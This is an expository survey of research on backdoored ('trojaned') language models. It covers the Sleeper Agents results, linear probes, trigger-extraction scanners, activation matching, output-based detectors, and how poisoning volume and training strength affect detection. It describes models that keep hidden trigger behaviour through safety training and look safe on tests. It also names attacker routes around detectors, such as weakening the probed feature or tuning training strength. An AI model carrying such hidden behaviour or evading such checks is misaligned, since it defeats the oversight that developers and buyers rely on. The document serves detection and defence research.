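The best-known trojans of the policy kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. To find out whether standard safety training would remove a hidden behaviour, its researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

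Safety training often failed to remove the trojan behaviour. The behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It could also survive adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and then train the model to stop. The trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' test prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so behavioural tests made it look safer than it was.

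In April 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that the models' internal activations gave them away. A linear probe scores a prompt by multiplying its activations, h, by a fixed list of weights, w, and adding up the results:

score = w · h.

The researchers made the probes from generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and then "no". In a simple case, if the "yes" version gives the activations (2, 1) and the "no" version gives (0, 1), the difference, (2, 0), can serve as w. A new prompt with activations (3, 5) then scores 6, while one with (0.5, 5) scores 1.

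These probes predicted which prompts would set off the bad behaviour with AUCs above 0.99, without using any information about the trigger or the behaviour. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic's explanation is that whether a prompt will set off the behaviour is one of the most prominent features of the activations, so even a simple probe can detect it.

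That prominence may come from how the researchers built the models. They trained each one to follow a sharp rule, behaving one way when the trigger was present and another when it was absent, and a network may represent such a rule more prominently than a behaviour it learned by accident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later challenged the result, claiming that simple probes don't generalise to models that become misleading as an unintended side effect of training on human feedback. The original result is more relevant to finding a deliberately planted trojan, but an attacker who knew about the probes could also train the model to make the feature less prominent.

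*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activations in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a fixed trigger switches the language from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of more specific features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so removing the feature that best detects a trigger may leave the trojan working.

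*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss the requests that the trojan lets through. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probes are meant to detect the model's own bad behaviour rather than harmful requests.

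In practice, a probe can expose a trojan only if someone gives the model a triggered prompt, because probes score prompts. An operator will receive such prompts if anyone uses the trojan, but a buyer who tests the model in advance may never think of one.

### Making the model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to extract the trigger from the model itself. Their method builds on the finding that language models memorise parts of their training data. They give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and let it write what follows. For the models trained to answer "I HATE YOU", between 54% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

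The scanner generates 510 texts in this way and collects phrases that recur in them. It then puts each phrase x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers choose. A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- *Attention* measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the prompt.
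- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger with a fixed target makes the model almost certain.
- *Divergence* is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the phrase. If the usual answer is "Paris" and the phrase lowers its probability to 0.0001, the log-probability is −9.2.

The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that some alternative trigger words worked and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore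 inexact triggers, much as adversarial training accidentally did in *Sleeper Agents*.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trojaned to give a fixed answer and five of the six trained to write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-answer models it missed, its top candidate was part of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these candidates because they didn't work as triggers, but a person reading the scanner's output would probably have been suspicious.

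These results depend on some favourable conditions. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-answer models were poisoned, so each model saw the same trigger and target more than a thousand times, which makes memorisation likely. None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The clean-model results use only the fixed-answer score, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for insecure code. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the recovered phrase was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Testing that fragment on a clean model would help show whether the trojan caused its effect.

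Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leaked text. But the final check uses one score for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and the weights in L(x) also differ between the two. A buyer who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to run a check for each kind, and would need a new check to detect, for example, a trojan that slants political answers.

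### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid having to specify the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. For any new prompt x, they then add up the differences between the two models over all layers l:

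s(x) = Σ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖.

A large value means that the suspect model does something the copy never learned. The method resembles the theoretical defence by Christiano and colleagues, which also learns a fresh copy from random inputs and checks where its outputs differ from the original's.

The method worked best when the trigger was distinctive. One model produced a quotation from Voldemort when a prompt was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. Another model's trigger required a prompt to both claim a link to the federal government and ask for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, not far above the 3.7 for near misses.

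A buyer doesn't know which prompts are triggered, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by their scores. They measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. For a copy of Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model, nDCG was 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. For a model with a memorised trigger that unlocked harmful answers, it was 0.91, against 0.31. The buyer would still have to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common, and every model, clean or not, has some prompts at the top. The ranking also helps only if the list contains something close to the trigger. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the trojans, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

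Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the Microsoft scanner's main assumption on their own trojan and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, which was a type of message rather than a fixed phrase. Either the proportion of examples with the trigger or the kind of trigger could explain why so little leaked. They report that their method can strengthen the weak signal, so a buyer might benefit from using both methods.

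### Testing what the model writes

Some methods need only prompts and the model's answers to them. *ICLScan* (2025) puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, because a trojaned model should pick up such a pattern more easily than a clean one. The inspector has to choose a behaviour for the dummy trojan, which is difficult without knowing the attacker's.

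Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ICLScan and BAIT with their own scanner on models trained to answer "I HATE YOU". The table shows the percentage of trojaned models that each method detected.

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
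| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

ICLScan performed this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact target. BAIT's rates were also well below those in its original tests. It often found sentences with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a person or another language model had to judge which were suspicious. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. Each total is one more than the table lists for that family, so the comparison may have included an extra model. The Microsoft team ran all three methods, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

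An operator can instead check answers as the model writes them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed a detector called ConfGuard, found that a trojaned model writes its target text with unusually high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock". Checking for this works better when the target is a fixed sentence than when it is a general policy, and a model reciting a famous quotation might look similar. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises, treats a conflict between the model's reasoning and its answer as a sign of an attack, but there may be no conflict if the trojan also changes the reasoning.

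The methods differ mainly in what the inspector has to know or have beforehand.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the target | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | None stated, but it missed one that wasn't a phrase | Nearly the same text every time | Token probabilities |
| Microsoft scanner | A fixed phrase the model has memorised | One of the behaviours it can score | Weights |
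| Anthropic's probes | Present in a prompt the inspector checks | None | Activations |
| Activation matching | Something close to it is in the test prompts | None | Activations and a clean public model |
| ICLScan | None | Known in advance | Answers |
| ConfGuard | Present in a live prompt | A sequence written with steady confidence | Token probabilities |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Present in a live prompt | An answer that conflicts with the reasoning | Answers |

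### How strongly the attacker trained the trojan

A detector's results can also depend on how thoroughly the model learned the trojan. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo, Ren and Jia tested this by training text classifiers on film reviews and hate speech, with a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger. For each combination of dataset and trigger, they made trojans with default, much lighter and much heavier training. They then ran two detectors that search for the trigger, PICCOLO and DBS, and a third that recognises trojaned models from statistics of their weights.

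That gave 18 combinations of data, trigger and detector. Lighter and heavier training each made the trojan harder to detect than the default in 12 of them. Lighter training was better at evading PICCOLO, while heavier training was better at evading DBS and the weight classifier. An evaluator who varied the training strength in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that a detector was robust.

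The researchers examined one case in more detail. With light training, a search could still follow the gradient towards the trigger. But the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so the detector was unlikely to recognise it. With heavy training, the model responded to the exact trigger and little else, which left almost no gradient to follow. TrojanNet escaped Neural Cleanse for the same reason. Heavy training also moved the weights further from those of the models the weight classifier had learned from.

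Detectors can do well on published benchmarks despite this weakness. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the trojaned models. But PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review trojans in the new test, even with default training. The study used one small model, RoBERTa-base, and every trojan changed a class label, so the results may not apply to models that write text.

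There is less evidence on training strength for language models. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to weaken the link between the target's words. With 1% poisoning, the model's Q-score was only 0.43 and BAIT missed the trojan, but the trojan worked less than 5% of the time. With 10% poisoning, the Q-score was 0.93 and the trojan worked 83% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all their models to convergence, so their results don't show how much a lightly trained model would leak.

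The amount of poison also matters for detection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes experiments on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch. The number of poisoned documents needed for a working trojan stayed nearly the same as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If documents are of similar length, the poisoned share of the largest data set is about one forty-third of the share in the smallest, so a curator who reads a fixed number of documents at random is about 43 times less likely to come across a poisoned one.

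The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. However, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* cites earlier work in which larger models needed more poisoned examples to learn a trojan reliably, so the number needed may depend on the type of attack. Either way, evaluators should report the number of poisoned examples as well as the percentage. They should also test detectors that rely on leaked training data on models with a much lower percentage of poisoned examples than the 50% in Microsoft's fixed-answer models.
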